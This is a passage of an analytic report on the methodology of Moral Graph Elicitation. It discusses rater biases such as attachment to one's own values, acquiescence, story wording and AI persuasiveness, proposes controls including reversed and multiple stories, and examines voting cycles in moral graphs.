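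### Seeing one's own values as a stranger's true self

People can favor their own values without being selfish or partisan. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that people tend to think everyone's "true self", the deepest and most authentic part of a person, is good. They also found that observers' own moral values influence what they take another person's true self to be.

Their materials closely resembled very short transition stories. Participants read about someone unlike them in almost every way who used to behave or believe one way but now did the opposite. In an experiment with 130 people, some changes were for the better, some for the worse, and some neutral, such as a change of taste in computers. Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self, from a "surface self" learned from society, or from neither. They credited the true self more often when the change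 was for the better.

The experiment most directly relevant to wisdom votes asked 201 participants about eight personal changes with a political slant. Four were conservative, such as from atheism to religion or from promiscuity to monogamy, and four were liberal, such as from sexism to equality or from denying global warming to supporting the environment. Participants rated how far they agreed that something deep within the person had always been calling them to change, and that this true self had then emerged. Both liberals and conservatives agreed more when the change matched their own politics, but the effect was small. This match accounted for about 4% of the relevant variation in ratings, with a confidence interval that began at zero.

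Lee and Feldman (2025) found a much larger effect when they repeated both experiments with 803 Americans in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*. They registered their plan before collecting the data, which makes it harder to choose a flattering analysis afterwards. The match accounted for about 35% of the variation. The average ratings on a nine-point scale were as follows.

| Raters | Changes in a liberal direction | Changes in a conservative direction |
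|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| Independents | 5.75 | 5.64 |
| Conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The general preference for good changes also replicated, though it was weaker than in the original study. Lee and Feldman's participants gave an average true-self rating of 6.81 after changes for the better and 5.23 after changes for the worse. When participants had to choose between the true self and the surface self, some cases did not fit this pattern. For a boss who had changed for the better, 180 people chose the true self and 224 chose the surface self.

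FORRT's *Value Judgments and the True Self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this replication as the only one so far and records it as successful. Lee and Feldman also cite looser repetitions by De Freitas and colleagues and by Lefebvre and Krettenauer, which likewise found that people believe the true self is good. The political experiment has had less follow-up, so the evidence for its large effect comes mostly from one sample in a single country.

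MGE's stories almost encourage this way of thinking. Klingefjord and colleagues explain that someone who moves from discipline to curiosity will probably believe the change clarified what had been important to them all along. This resembles the statement about something deep within a person that had always been calling them. A rater who values curiosity may read the astronomy story, feel that the narrator has finally discovered who they are, and vote yes without wanting their own card to win, while a rater who values discipline may think the narrator has drifted away from something.

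The experiments don't show that people refuse to recognize growth toward views they don't share. On the nine-point scale, conservatives' average rating for liberal changes was above the midpoint of 5, and liberals' average rating for conservative changes was only just below it. Believing that a change came from someone's true self also differs from believing that it made them wiser. Participants probably care less about a card they wrote ten minutes ago than about a lifelong political outlook, so the bias in wisdom votes could be far smaller than the table suggests.

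Commonness and attachment may also overlap. Lee and Feldman asked how well each change fitted social norms, and for the political changes these answers correlated with the true-self ratings at 0.10 to 0.30. A rater who holds a common value could therefore see a move towards it as an improvement both because the value is common and because they hold it.

### A three-way comparison

To measure how much raters' attachment to their own values affects their wisdom votes, a new trial could show the same story to three groups. For the story in which the narrator moves from discipline to curiosity, the groups would be people who hold discipline as a value, people who hold curiosity, and people who hold neither. Each rater would answer the usual wisdom question alone, without seeing labels or anyone else's votes.

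The story is the same for every group, so its quality can't explain a difference between the groups. The table shows invented results for the percentage of each group that says the narrator became wiser.

| Discipline holders (moving away) | Curiosity holders (moving towards) | Hold neither | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 60% | Holding a value makes no difference |
| 40% | 80% | 60% | People defend their own value and welcome converts to it |
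| 60% | 80% | 60% | People welcome converts but don't resist leaving |
| 75% | 60% | 60% | Holders know the old value's faults, or want to seem humble |

If the 40–80–60 pattern appeared across many stories, arrows would depend on who happened to vote. Suppose half the voters on this story hold curiosity, a tenth hold discipline, and the rest hold neither. Then 68% will say that the narrator became wiser. If half hold discipline and a tenth hold curiosity, only 52% will, even though the values themselves haven't changed. In the regression for wisdom votes introduced earlier, the 40–80–60 pattern corresponds to a bonus of about 0.98 when the rater holds the new value (a) and a penalty of about 0.81 when the rater holds the old one (b).

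The 60–80–60 pattern is roughly what one might expect if the true-self effect leads raters to favor their own value but not to cling to it. Votes for leaving one's own value would then be about as trustworthy as outsiders' votes, and only the curiosity holders' votes would need correction. The 75–60–60 pattern would be the most interesting result for MGE. People who have lived by discipline may know better than anyone where it fails, in which case their votes deserve extra weight, or they may just want to look open-minded. Asking them to name a situation in which living by discipline had worked out badly for them would help distinguish these explanations, since modesty alone wouldn't give them an example.

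Equal percentages would not prove that the raters recognized wisdom, because the comparison isolates only the effect of holding a value.

The comparison is also weakened because experimenters can't assign people their values at random. Discipline holders may be older or have more children than curiosity holders, and they may understand the discipline card better. Experimenters can, however, randomize when people vote, with half the participants judging the stories before their interview and half after it. If people defend their value only after the interview, then putting it into words probably created the attachment, and the trial could avoid much of the problem by collecting votes first. Reading the stories first might influence what people say in the interview, so the stories in this part of the trial should concern a different question from the one the participant will discuss.

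A trial needs about 170 votes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 60% among outsiders to 45% among people leaving their own value. It needs more if the drop is smaller or the same people vote several times. The original trial had about six participants for each of its 85 values, which is far too few to compare the groups on a single pair, but its votes might be enough if pooled across all pairs.

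That analysis may not require a new trial, because the Meaning Alignment Institute released data on its participants and their contributions. An analyst could sort the existing votes by whether the rater held the old value, the new value, or neither. The analyst could also remove every vote by someone who held the value that won, and count how many of the 100 arrows still have a majority.

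## Would people also approve the reverse change?

If discipline holders, curiosity holders and everyone else approve the astronomy story at the same rate, attachment to a value can't explain the votes. But each group may contain the same share of people who would approve any story. Survey researchers have worried about this habit, called acquiescence bias, for more than sixty years. They usually test for it by reversing the question for some respondents and checking whether agreement turns into disagreement.

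### Why a story of insight invites a yes

In 1981, the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser collected three explanations for acquiescence. Some people are agreeable by temperament, some defer to whoever is asking, and some say "yes" when they don't know how to answer. The last explanation seems especially likely for a wisdom vote, since few people have had to decide whether a stranger became wiser by paying attention to different things.

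The story's structure adds to the pressure on the rater to say yes. The narrator describes an old mistake and then a discovery, and by the end has more or less answered the question the rater is about to get. To say no, the rater has to contradict the only person who knows what happened. Klingefjord and colleagues partly intended this, since they rely on the stories to convey what they mean by "wiser", but explaining the question this way also hints at the answer.

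### How much agreement is automatic?

Hill and Roberts (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, correct an error in their 2023 article but stand by its main result. They found that acquiescence raises estimates of how many people hold conspiracy beliefs and political misperceptions by up to 50%. They asked people in the United States and China 53 questions, showing respondents either the original statement or its opposite at random. On all but one question, more people appeared to hold the belief when they had to agree with a statement to express it than when they had to disagree. Paying respondents for correct answers did not solve the problem.

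A few of the statements were about what people ought to do, which brings them closer to a wisdom vote. For example, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept an election result even if they narrowly lose. When the statement instead said that candidates need not accept a narrow loss, only 52% disagreed.

Suppose that respondents read those two statements as exact opposites, and that some respondents agree with anything while the rest answer sincerely. The automatic agreers count as supporters of the norm when they see the first statement and as opponents when they see the second, so their share would equal the gap between the versions, 28 percentage points. Among the other 72% of respondents, about 72% would support the norm (52 ÷ 72). Hill and Roberts instead assume that acquiescence shifts measured support equally far in opposite directions in the two versions, so their correction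 amounts to taking the midpoint, 66%.

The size of the bias also depends on which survey panel the respondents come from. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* reanalyzes the original American data, collected on the online platform Lucid, and reports two new surveys. The average gap was about 15 points in the original data and about 12 points when the researchers repeated the survey on Lucid in 2025. It was only about 5 points on Bovitz–Forthright, a panel with a better record for honest and attentive answers.

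The same surveys show that it is risky to guess who the yes-sayers are. The 2023 article reported more acquiescence among less educated people, as earlier researchers had. But the survey vendor had coded the education of 14 respondents as −3105, and once Hill and Roberts removed those values, the relationship reversed. *Survey quality and acquiescence bias* attributes the reversed pattern to inattentive and fraudulent respondents, some of whom had probably invented their postgraduate degrees. On the better panel, education made no difference. On the other platform, attention checks reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

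The range of 5% to 15% is only a reasonable starting guess for automatic agreement in the trial, because MGE recruited through Prolific rather than either of these panels, and a question about wisdom differs from one about elections.

Psychologists often handle acquiescence with a balanced scale, a questionnaire in which agreeing with half of the items counts towards a trait and agreeing with the other half counts against it. Someone who agrees with everything scores in the middle. *The American Voter*, a 1960 study of US elections by Campbell and colleagues, showed how an unbalanced scale can mislead. Other researchers had concluded that less educated Americans were more authoritarian, but their questionnaire treated agreement as a sign of authoritarianism, and less educated respondents agreed more with statements of any kind. In MGE, a yes always favors the change that GPT-4 narrated, so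 the stories are balanced only if GPT-4 also narrated the opposite changes.

### Proverbs and their opposites

In 1986, Karl Teigen tried a similar reversal with proverbs. According to *Obvious Theories*, a page on hindsight bias, he asked students at the University of Leicester to judge the truth of real proverbs and of their opposites. Most rated "Fear is stronger than love" as true. *Psychology and proverbs* (2010), a blog post apparently about the same study, adds that people also judged "Love is stronger than fear" to be true. "Most" could mean 55% or 95%, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't show how large it is.

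It is also unclear why the students agreed with opposite proverbs. Writers on hindsight bias cite the study as evidence that people who have just heard a claim feel they knew it all along. *Psychology and proverbs* disputes a similar explanation of why two made-up studies both seem plausible, arguing that most readers already believed both statements. The students may likewise have already believed both proverbs, since either fear or love can overcome the other. A student who agreed with both might have been agreeing automatically or thinking of a different occasion for each.

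### Telling the story in the other direction

A reversed-transition control applies the same idea to values. For discipline and curiosity, a researcher would first write the missing story, perhaps with the same prompts that produced the first one. In an invented example, the narrator used to follow whatever excited them and has a cupboard full of abandoned hobbies. A friend who practices the piano for twenty minutes every morning persuades them to study astronomy the same way. After a dull month, they can find their way around the night sky, and they conclude that curiosity leads nowhere without discipline.

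The two stories should match in length, in how badly things go at the start and in how happy the narrator is at the end. Before the vote, people who won't take part in it can rate how well written each story is, since a difference in style could also produce a difference in approval.

The software then randomly assigns each rater to one story and shows the usual question with the two values cards, placed to match that story's old and new values. No rater sees both stories, because someone who has just approved one direction might reject the other only to seem consistent. Random assignment gives each story roughly the same mix of people who hold the discipline value, people who hold the curiosity value, and people who tend to say yes to everything.

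Let F be the share of raters who approve the forward story, from discipline to curiosity, and R the share who approve the reversed one. (These letters are separate from those in the earlier regression.) As before, a is the share who would approve anything. Among everyone else, p is the share who approve the forward story after considering it, and q is the share who approve the reversed one. Then

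F = a + (1 − a)p

R = a + (1 − a)q

F − R = (1 − a)(p − q)

Automatic approvals add the same amount to F and R, so they cancel when one total is subtracted from the other. They still make the difference smaller, because only a share 1 − a of the raters are judging the stories. But as long as some raters are judging them, F − R is positive exactly when considered approval is higher for the forward story.

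The correction for opposite survey statements doesn't work here, because the reverse of a change is not its negation. A rater who denies that moving from discipline to curiosity made the narrator wiser may also deny that moving from curiosity to discipline would. The model therefore needs separate rates, p and q, whereas one rate was enough for the statements about elections.

Suppose 80% of raters approve the forward story. MGE would draw an arrow, and few people would question it. The table shows the possible makeup of that 80% if 70% of raters approve the reversed story and if only 15% do. Each case covers a range because two observed numbers can't determine three unknowns. In both cases, a can't be larger than R, because raters who would approve any story also approve the reversed one.

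| Approve the reversed story (R) | Would approve anything (a) | Considered approval, forward (p) | Considered approval, reversed (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0% | 80% | 70% |
| 70% | 50% | 60% | 40% |
| 70% | 70% | 33% | 0% |
| 15% | 0% | 80% | 15% |
| 15% | 15% | 76% | 0% |

When R is 70%, the 80% approval of the forward story is only weak evidence about curiosity. Considered approval of that story could be anywhere from 33% to 80%, and it falls below a majority if more than 60% of raters would approve any story. Even without the model, we can conclude that at least half of all raters would have approved whichever story they got, because the two groups differ only by chance and 80% and 70% together exceed 100% by 50 points.

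When R is 15%, automatic approval hardly matters. Even on the least favorable assumption, 76% of the raters who considered the forward story approved it. A gap this wide rules out the idea that people were approving whatever they read. But popularity could still explain the gap, since raters may approve the move towards curiosity and reject the move away from it only because curiosity is the accepted view.

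Detecting a small gap takes many raters. A trial needs about 290 raters per story for an 80% chance of telling 80% approval from 70%, while about ten per story would usually be enough to tell 80% from 15%. The original trial had at most 15 votes per arrow on average. A trial of that size could still pool all its pairs, which would give about 750 votes in each direction and measure the average gap to within 4 or 5 points. The margin would be slightly wider because each participant casts three votes.

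### What the trial shows about direction

The Meaning Alignment Institute has a different kind of evidence that direction mattered to raters. Raters could answer that the person in the story had become less wise, yet the institute dropped only two of its 71 potential arrows over direction.

Neither the institute nor Klingefjord and colleagues say whether GPT-4 ever wrote stories in both directions for the same pair of values. The one complete example in the paper runs from discipline to curiosity. Its prompts required GPT-4 to describe what became clearer about the "first" value, so the model had settled the order before it wrote the story. The institute calls the two discarded arrows "bidirectional", which could mean that raters read stories running both ways, or only that the votes on a single story split between "wiser" and "less wise". Anyone with the trial's code and exported votes could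 try to find out by checking whether any pair of values appears in both orders. Any such pairs would already provide a version of the control, though without random assignment.

If GPT-4 wrote stories for only one direction of each change, the "less wise" option is a much weaker check than a reversed story. Someone who approves everything will never choose it, and a rater who thinks the narrator merely changed interests has no reason to. A careful rater has read about the exhaustion that discipline caused and the pleasure that curiosity brought, but has to supply the case for discipline from memory. A reversed story would include that case, along with its own friend, turning point and happy ending.

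Few arrows would also have been discarded if raters had barely used the "less wise" answer. Suppose that 15 people voted on each of the 71 pairs, and that the team discarded an arrow when at least four of them answered "less wise". (The threshold is invented, because the institute mentions only a "substantial minority".) If every rater had an 8% chance of giving that answer on any story, regardless of its content, about two of the 71 arrows would fail. The low number of discarded arrows could therefore mean that raters agreed about wisdom or that they mostly went along with the stories. GPT-4 also selected the pairs, and if it picked good candidates for a gain in wisdom, disagreement about direction should be rare.

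Another result from the trial suggests that raters could resist a story. Klingefjord and colleagues report that participants found neither "Igniting Curiosity" nor the value about a healthy family environment to be better than the other. If participants read a story about someone moving from one of these values to the other and declined to approve the change, then at least some warm accounts of personal growth did not persuade them. However, the paper gives no vote counts for the pair, and an arrow between two values could also be missing because too few people voted.

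The Meaning Alignment Institute accepts that people can check the moral reasoning of a more capable AI system only if that system can't produce reasoning that "sounds good" for any change at all. This gives the Institute another reason to want the control, because asking one model to argue for both directions and comparing the approval rates tests that condition directly. If GPT-4 can get 80% approval for curiosity over discipline and nearly as much for the reverse, it already fails on that pair.

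### When the reversed story is a bad comparison

Some changes sound absurd in reverse. For example, a narrator might stop balancing honesty and tact by asking what respect for the other person requires, and start just saying whatever is true. Few readers would call that growth. If respect really covers everything that mattered about honesty, a low R is the correct result. But an absurd story can also make inattentive raters stop and answer no, even though they would have approved any change that sounded sensible.

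The formula assumes that automatic approval is equally common in both directions, so it gives the wrong result when the rates differ. Suppose 40% of raters automatically approve the forward story, but only 20% automatically approve the reversed one, and half of the remaining raters approve in each case. Then F is 70% and R is 60%. The forward story leads by 10 points, even though raters who considered the stories approved both at the same rate. Automatic approval may also depend on politics. Hill and Roberts found more acquiescence among strongly ideological respondents, and more when a statement suited a respondent's side. On the abortion question, one direction of a story might therefore get more automatic approval than the other even if neither sounds absurd.

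A third story, about a change for the worse but told as warmly as the other two, would help with this. For instance, the narrator might give up discipline and start avoiding anything that feels difficult, and end the story relieved and well rested. If nobody who thinks about this change approves it, its approval rate is an estimate of a. The story has to sound sensible enough that yes-sayers still approve it, or the estimate will be too low.

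It would also show which row of the table applies when F is 80% and R is 70%. If 60% of raters approve the change for the worse, considered approval is 50% for the forward story and 25% for the reversed one, so the arrow no longer has majority support. If 10% approve it, considered approval is about 78% and 67%, so most people who thought about either story believed that its narrator had become wiser.

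Such raters aren't necessarily confused. The person who drove themselves to exhaustion learned something by following their curiosity, and the person with the cupboard of abandoned hobbies learned something by practicing every day. Each value corrects a mistake that people make when they rely on the other alone. The proverbs had this problem too, and counting more votes on the same two stories won't resolve it.

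MGE can represent this because every arrow belongs to a context. "When motivation is an issue" covers both the exhausted narrator and the one who never finishes anything. A researcher could split it into "when someone is worn out by routine" and "when someone keeps giving up", then run both stories again under each context. If approval for curiosity is high only in the first context and approval for discipline is high only in the second, the graph should have two arrows pointing in opposite directions, each with its own context.

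## How far does the wording of a story decide the vote?

A reversed story gives a fair comparison only if it is as well written as the original. If GPT-4 writes a moving account of discovering curiosity and a dull one of discovering discipline, curiosity will get more votes even among raters who think the two values are equally wise.

### How GPT-4 argues for the new value

Before GPT-4 writes a transition story, it answers questions about what the two values share, what the new one clarifies, and how each item on the old card changes. For the discipline card, it replaced strategies for instilling discipline with guidance towards the user's passions, and wrote that the sense of achievement can be even more fulfilling when it comes from curiosity.

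The questions presuppose that the change is an improvement. None of the steps that Klingefjord and colleagues list covers what the person lost by changing, or when the old value would have worked better.

The finished story is lopsided as a result. By this report's count, only 35 of its 113 words describe the narrator's life under discipline, and nine of those are about feeling exhausted and uninspired. The other 78 describe the discovery of curiosity and its benefits. The narrator concludes that curiosity is the more "sustainable" way to grow, although the story covers only a conversation and some hours of reading. The story doesn't show whether the narrator was still studying astronomy a year later, which a parent choosing between the two values would want to know.

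Some of this slant is deliberate, since the stories are supposed to show raters what Klingefjord and colleagues mean by "wiser". They did not measure the "model bias" that they list as a limitation. The bias could come from the prompts, which make GPT-4 argue for whichever value comes second, or from the model, which may write more convincingly about some values than others. Telling the story in reverse cancels the slant from the prompts, because each value then comes second once, but it doesn't cancel a slant from the model. If GPT-4 is better at praising curiosity than discipline, curiosity could still win the comparison for that reason.

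Klingefjord and colleagues compare reading a story to deliberative democracy, in which people learn from one another before they vote. But in a deliberation, someone who values discipline can respond to criticism of it. In the trial, GPT-4 wrote both the case for curiosity and the criticism of discipline, and raters could only vote on the result.

### How a description can tilt a judgment

Psychologists call the ease with which a person takes in a text processing fluency. Readers can mistake this ease for a sign that a claim is true or an idea is good, which may be why a proverb that rhymes can sound wiser than the same advice without the rhyme. The astronomy story is very easy to read because it has one narrator, one turning point and no complications. An honest account of how someone's values changed would often be messier.

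A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by describing the same facts differently, such as counting the lives a treatment saves instead of the lives it fails to save. GPT-4's narrator describes discipline as pushing oneself to stick to routines. The narrator could have described the same behavior by saying "I kept my promises to myself even when I was tired," which makes discipline sound admirable.

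The writer of a story also decides its facts. The wisdom question is about the person in the story, and GPT-4 has made that person miserable before the change and happy after it. A rater may reasonably answer yes because this narrator clearly learned something, but that answer isn't evidence of how often discipline exhausts people or how often curiosity lasts. Yet the moral graph counts the vote as evidence about the two values whenever motivation is an issue.

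Even a small effect of wording can change the graph. Suppose raters would split evenly on a plainly told story, and better writing shifts their judgments by 0.2 standard deviations, half the shift that the vote counts produced in the experiment with the dog and lifeboat stories. If judgments follow a normal curve, approval rises from 50% to about 58%. With 15 independent raters, the chance that a majority approves rises from 50% to about 74%.

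The story is one of several things that developers control. *Participatory Moral AI Is Not Neutral* (2026) is about a related approach, in which researchers poll people on hypothetical dilemmas and use the combined votes to train an AI model's policy. The paper identifies three choices that developers make before anyone votes: which features of a dilemma to put to a vote, whom to ask, and how to frame the question. MGE's designers leave much of this to software. GPT-4 proposes which values to compare, the matching program sends each story to raters with similar values, and the story frames the question.

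Research on voting advice shows how much such choices can matter. Smartvote, a Swiss website, recommends candidates and parties by comparing their answers to policy questions with the voter's own. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes an analysis of Smartvote data in which seemingly small decisions substantially changed the recommendations. The weak points it identifies include the choice of questions, the formula for measuring similarity, and the way candidates report their positions. Unlike Smartvote users, who begin with their own opinions, MGE raters begin with a text that argues for one of the answers, so there is even more reason to test how the wording affects them.

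### How persuasive is text written by a machine?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

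The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research, and earned more when they persuaded more. They raised agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control conversation, and the AI systems raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

The AI systems' advantage over the debaters seems to have come from the amount of text. In the first experiment, the AI systems averaged 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held an AI system to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practiced against the AI that beat them. An AI system made about 37 checkable claims per conversation without these limits and about 12 with them. Across the groups of persuaders, the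 average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were.

This result is partly reassuring for MGE. The astronomy story is short and contains hardly any claims that a reader could check, so GPT-4 had little chance to overwhelm anyone with information. A person writing at the same length might be just as persuasive. But the coached debaters and the limited AI system still raised agreement by almost 10 points each with short messages, compared with the control conversation. Those conversations had several replies, so a single story may have less effect.

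Another finding weakens the argument that a vote against one's own value is especially good evidence. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to an AI system ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group. Someone who values discipline but votes for curiosity may therefore have recognized a wiser value, or may have been swayed by a persuasive text they had just read.

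Participants were also poor judges of whether what they had been told was accurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.05) to whether participants felt that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants feeling that they had learned a lot. Most participants in the MGE trial also said they had learned something about other people's values. They may well have, but Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that people's sense of having learned something is weak evidence that they did.

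Most of the change in attitudes faded. Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. MGE collects its votes right after the story, when the effect of the writing is probably near its strongest.

The fourth experiment measured behavior. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI system or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a control conversation, the AI system raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

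Agreement and donations don't measure wisdom. Someone's agreement with a policy can rise by 10 points whether the policy is good or bad, and the size of a donation doesn't show whether the donor understands charity any better than before. The participants also weren't comparing two values. The experiments show that text with plenty of material can greatly change people's responses, and that people often can't tell whether the change was justified.

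Many human persuaders said they relied mainly on stories, the other person's values, or careful listening, and their conversations were no more persuasive than those built on facts. Confident language did not explain the AI systems' advantage either. So the number of reasons a transition story appears to give could matter more than its descriptions of lit-up eyes and buzzing minds. A good test would vary the two separately.

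### Several stories for the same pair

If raters see only one story about a change, nobody can tell whether they approved of the change or of that story. Adding raters doesn't help, because they all read the same story. Researchers can separate the two by writing several stories for each pair of values and dividing the raters among them.

Suppose that average approval across all the stories one might reasonably write about a pair is 60%, and that approval of individual stories varies around this with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If K is the number of stories and n the total number of raters, split evenly among the stories, the variance of the measured approval is

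0.15² / K + (0.60 × 0.40 − 0.15²) / n

The first term depends on which stories happened to be written, and only more stories can reduce it. The standard error is about 15 points with one story and 1,000 raters, but less than 7 with ten stories and only 100 raters. Using more stories would help even a study as small as the original trial. With 15 raters, the standard error is about 19 points if they all read the same story and about 13 if each reads a different one.

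Averaging across stories removes the quirks of each one but not a slant they share, and ten stories from the same GPT-4 prompts would probably all treat discipline as tiring. Some stories should come from other models, some from people who made the change themselves, and some from people who still hold the old value and were asked to describe the change fairly. If voters prefer curiosity whichever kind of author wrote the story, favorable writing is unlikely to explain the result. The arrow shouldn't go into the graph if they prefer curiosity only in GPT-4's stories.

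Researchers can also keep the author's reasons and change only the style. A plain version of the astronomy story might read: "I used to rely on routines and role models, and I was often tired. Then I noticed I study longer when a subject interests me, without forcing myself. I now think curiosity is a better way to achieve things." An ornate version would add the friend, the stars and the excitement. Before the vote, other readers would list the reasons they find in each version, to check that the rewriting hasn't added or removed any.

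If 66% of raters approve the ornate version and 52% the plain one, the ornate style raises approval by 14 percentage points. Detecting a difference of that size with 80% probability takes about 190 raters per version. That is too many to recruit for every arrow, but a study could test 20 pairs with 10 raters per version and estimate the average effect of ornate writing.

### When length explains part of a lead

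A regression can estimate the effect of style without a matching plain version of every story. Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots, uses one to predict votes from which chatbots competed and how their answers differed in length and in formatting such as headings, lists and bold text. It then ranks the chatbots by how the regression predicts they would do if their answers were similar in style.

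For wisdom votes, the earlier regression for popularity and attachment would gain a term such as d·L, where L is the length of the story and d is how much each unit of length changes the log odds of a yes. Other terms could count the pleasant words attached to each value, or measure how much of the story is about the new value. This works only if the same pair of values appears in stories of different lengths, because otherwise the regression can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the values themselves.

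In an invented example, 100 raters read stories about moving from discipline to curiosity, and another 100 read stories about the reverse. GPT-4 tends to write more about curiosity, so most of the stories favoring curiosity are long.

| Change in the story | Short stories (100 words) | Long stories (200 words) | All stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline to curiosity | 15 of 25 approve (60%) | 60 of 75 approve (80%) | 75% |
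| Curiosity to discipline | 30 of 75 approve (40%) | 15 of 25 approve (60%) | 45% |

Curiosity appears to lead discipline by 30 points, but its lead is 20 points among both short and long stories. A long story gets 20 points more approval than a short one, whichever value it favors, and three quarters of the stories favoring curiosity are long, compared with one quarter of those favoring discipline. This difference in length accounts for the other 10 points.

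The remaining 20-point lead has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 35 points, so curiosity is probably still ahead. If approval had instead been 70% for long stories and 40% for short ones, whatever the direction, curiosity would have led by 15 points overall, entirely because of length.

### Persuasive for good reasons

Correcting for a story's length could remove some of the moral insight that MGE tries to collect, much as correcting for popularity can. A story should persuade people if it contains good reasons, and a longer story has room for more of them. Raters who approve more long stories than short ones may be responding to reasons they would otherwise have missed.

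Hackenburg and colleagues' data support part of this objection. When they included the number of words and the number of claims in the same model, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion. But accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion, so participants seem to have responded to the presence of reasons without being able to check them.

A better test would be to change the reasons in a story and see whether the votes change. One version of the astronomy story could add padding, such as a description of the café where the friends met. Another could add a relevant reason, such as that the narrator had abandoned every earlier routine within a month but is still reading about astronomy after a year. A third could add an irrelevant reason, such as that a favorite singer also gave up routines. All three additions would be the same length.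 The table shows two possible patterns of results, using invented figures.

| Version of the story | Approval if raters weigh reasons | Approval if raters respond to length |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 55% |
| With padding | 55% | 65% |
| With a relevant reason | 67% | 65% |
| With an irrelevant reason | 55% | 65% |

Correcting for length would be a mistake in the left-hand pattern, where only the relevant reason changed anyone's vote, but is justified in the right-hand pattern. If both kinds of reason raised approval but padding didn't, raters would be counting reasons without weighing them, and correcting for length alone wouldn't fix this.

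Somebody has to decide which reasons are relevant, so the test itself depends on a judgment. That judgment is usually easier than the one being tested. For example, people who disagree about whether curiosity is wiser than discipline can agree that a singer's habits are irrelevant to the question.

Even a relevant reason can be false, and raters have no way to check it. GPT-4 can write that its narrator studied astronomy for a year as easily as for an evening. Researchers could instead find people who stopped relying on discipline, including those who later returned to it, and ask how it went. Raters could then read a few of these accounts, chosen at random, along with the number of people who were glad they had changed.

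## What do cycles in the combined votes show?

Even if good stories and fair controls make each arrow in a moral graph trustworthy by itself, the arrows can still contradict one another. Suppose raters judge curiosity wiser than discipline, discipline wiser than family harmony, and family harmony wiser than curiosity. These three arrows form a cycle, so a developer can't use them to determine which value is wisest.

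Sensible raters can produce cycles in the combined votes, and careless raters can produce a graph without any, so the number of cycles doesn't prove whether raters were confused or judging something real.

### How consistent people produce an inconsistent crowd

Suppose three parents rank the three values by wisdom.

| Parent | Wisest | Middle | Least wise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Curiosity | Discipline | Family harmony |
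| Ben | Discipline | Family harmony | Curiosity |
| Chloe | Family harmony | Curiosity | Discipline |

Ana, Ben and Chloe each have a consistent ranking, but their two-to-one majorities form a cycle. Ana and Chloe put curiosity above discipline, Ana and Ben put discipline above family harmony, and Ben and Chloe put family harmony above curiosity. This is Condorcet's paradox, which Muñoz illustrates in *Sources of Transitivity* with three people choosing between apples, bananas and cherries. If three people each pick one of the six possible orders at random, 12 of the 216 combinations (about 5.6%) produce a cycle.

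A person who ranks the three options consistently can agree with at most two of the three majorities in such a cycle. If everyone ranks consistently and votes on all three pairs, the majorities can therefore add up to at most 200%. Majorities of 80%, 75% and 70% add up to 225%, which would mean that the raters weren't all answering the same question or that some individuals' own judgments formed a cycle.

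MGE doesn't meet the condition that everyone votes on every pair. Its software matches stories to raters, so different people vote on different arrows, which allows cycles that an ordinary election would rule out. Suppose raters belong to two camps. One ranks curiosity above family harmony and family harmony above discipline, and the other has the opposite order. If everyone voted on every pair, the larger camp would win all three comparisons and no cycle would form. But suppose the software sends the comparison of curiosity with discipline mostly to the second camp, and the two comparisons involving family harmony mostly to the first. Then curiosity beats family harmony, family harmony beats discipline, and discipline beats curiosity.

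### Four causes of a cycle

Klingefjord and colleagues expect cycles on questions that are mainly about who wins and who loses power, where no value can balance the two sides. They would then train separate models for different people or settle the matter another way, such as by a vote. That makes sense if conflict between groups causes the cycle. An analyst can check this by sorting raters into groups and counting each group's votes separately. If conflict is the cause, the cycle should disappear within each group.

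A cycle can also come from a context that is too broad. Curiosity may be wiser than discipline for a child worn out by drills, discipline wiser than family harmony in the week before an exam, and family harmony wiser than curiosity when arguments about homework keep ruining evenings. These judgments are compatible, but all three situations could fall under "When motivation is an issue". The right response is to narrow the contexts rather than train separate models, because a single parent could agree with all three arrows.

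When each pair gets few votes, chance alone can produce a cycle. Suppose the three values have a true order and 60% of all possible raters would judge each pair correctly. As calculated earlier, a majority of 15 such raters is right about 79% of the time. If the three votes are independent, they form a cycle about 17% of the time (0.79 × 0.21), even though the majority views of all possible raters contain no cycle. With 101 raters per pair, the chance of a cycle drops to about 2%.

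Finally, the values may have no order, as seemed true of curiosity and a healthy family environment in the trial. If raters have to choose between values like these, their votes are close to coin tosses, and three coin tosses form a cycle a quarter of the time. Unlike cycles caused by too few votes, these don't settle into a stable order as votes accumulate. The direction of each arrow changes from one sample to the next or depends on which story was better written, so it is more accurate to draw none.

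### How PageRank passes credit along a chain

Cycles matter more when a method passes credit along a chain of arrows, as PageRank does. Klingefjord and colleagues give an example in which the arrows run B → A → D. Counting only incoming arrows, A and D tie at one each.

PageRank models a person moving through the graph. At each step, they follow an arrow with probability 0.85, the usual damping factor, and otherwise jump to a random value. If a value has no outgoing arrow, they always jump. A value's score is the share of time they spend there.

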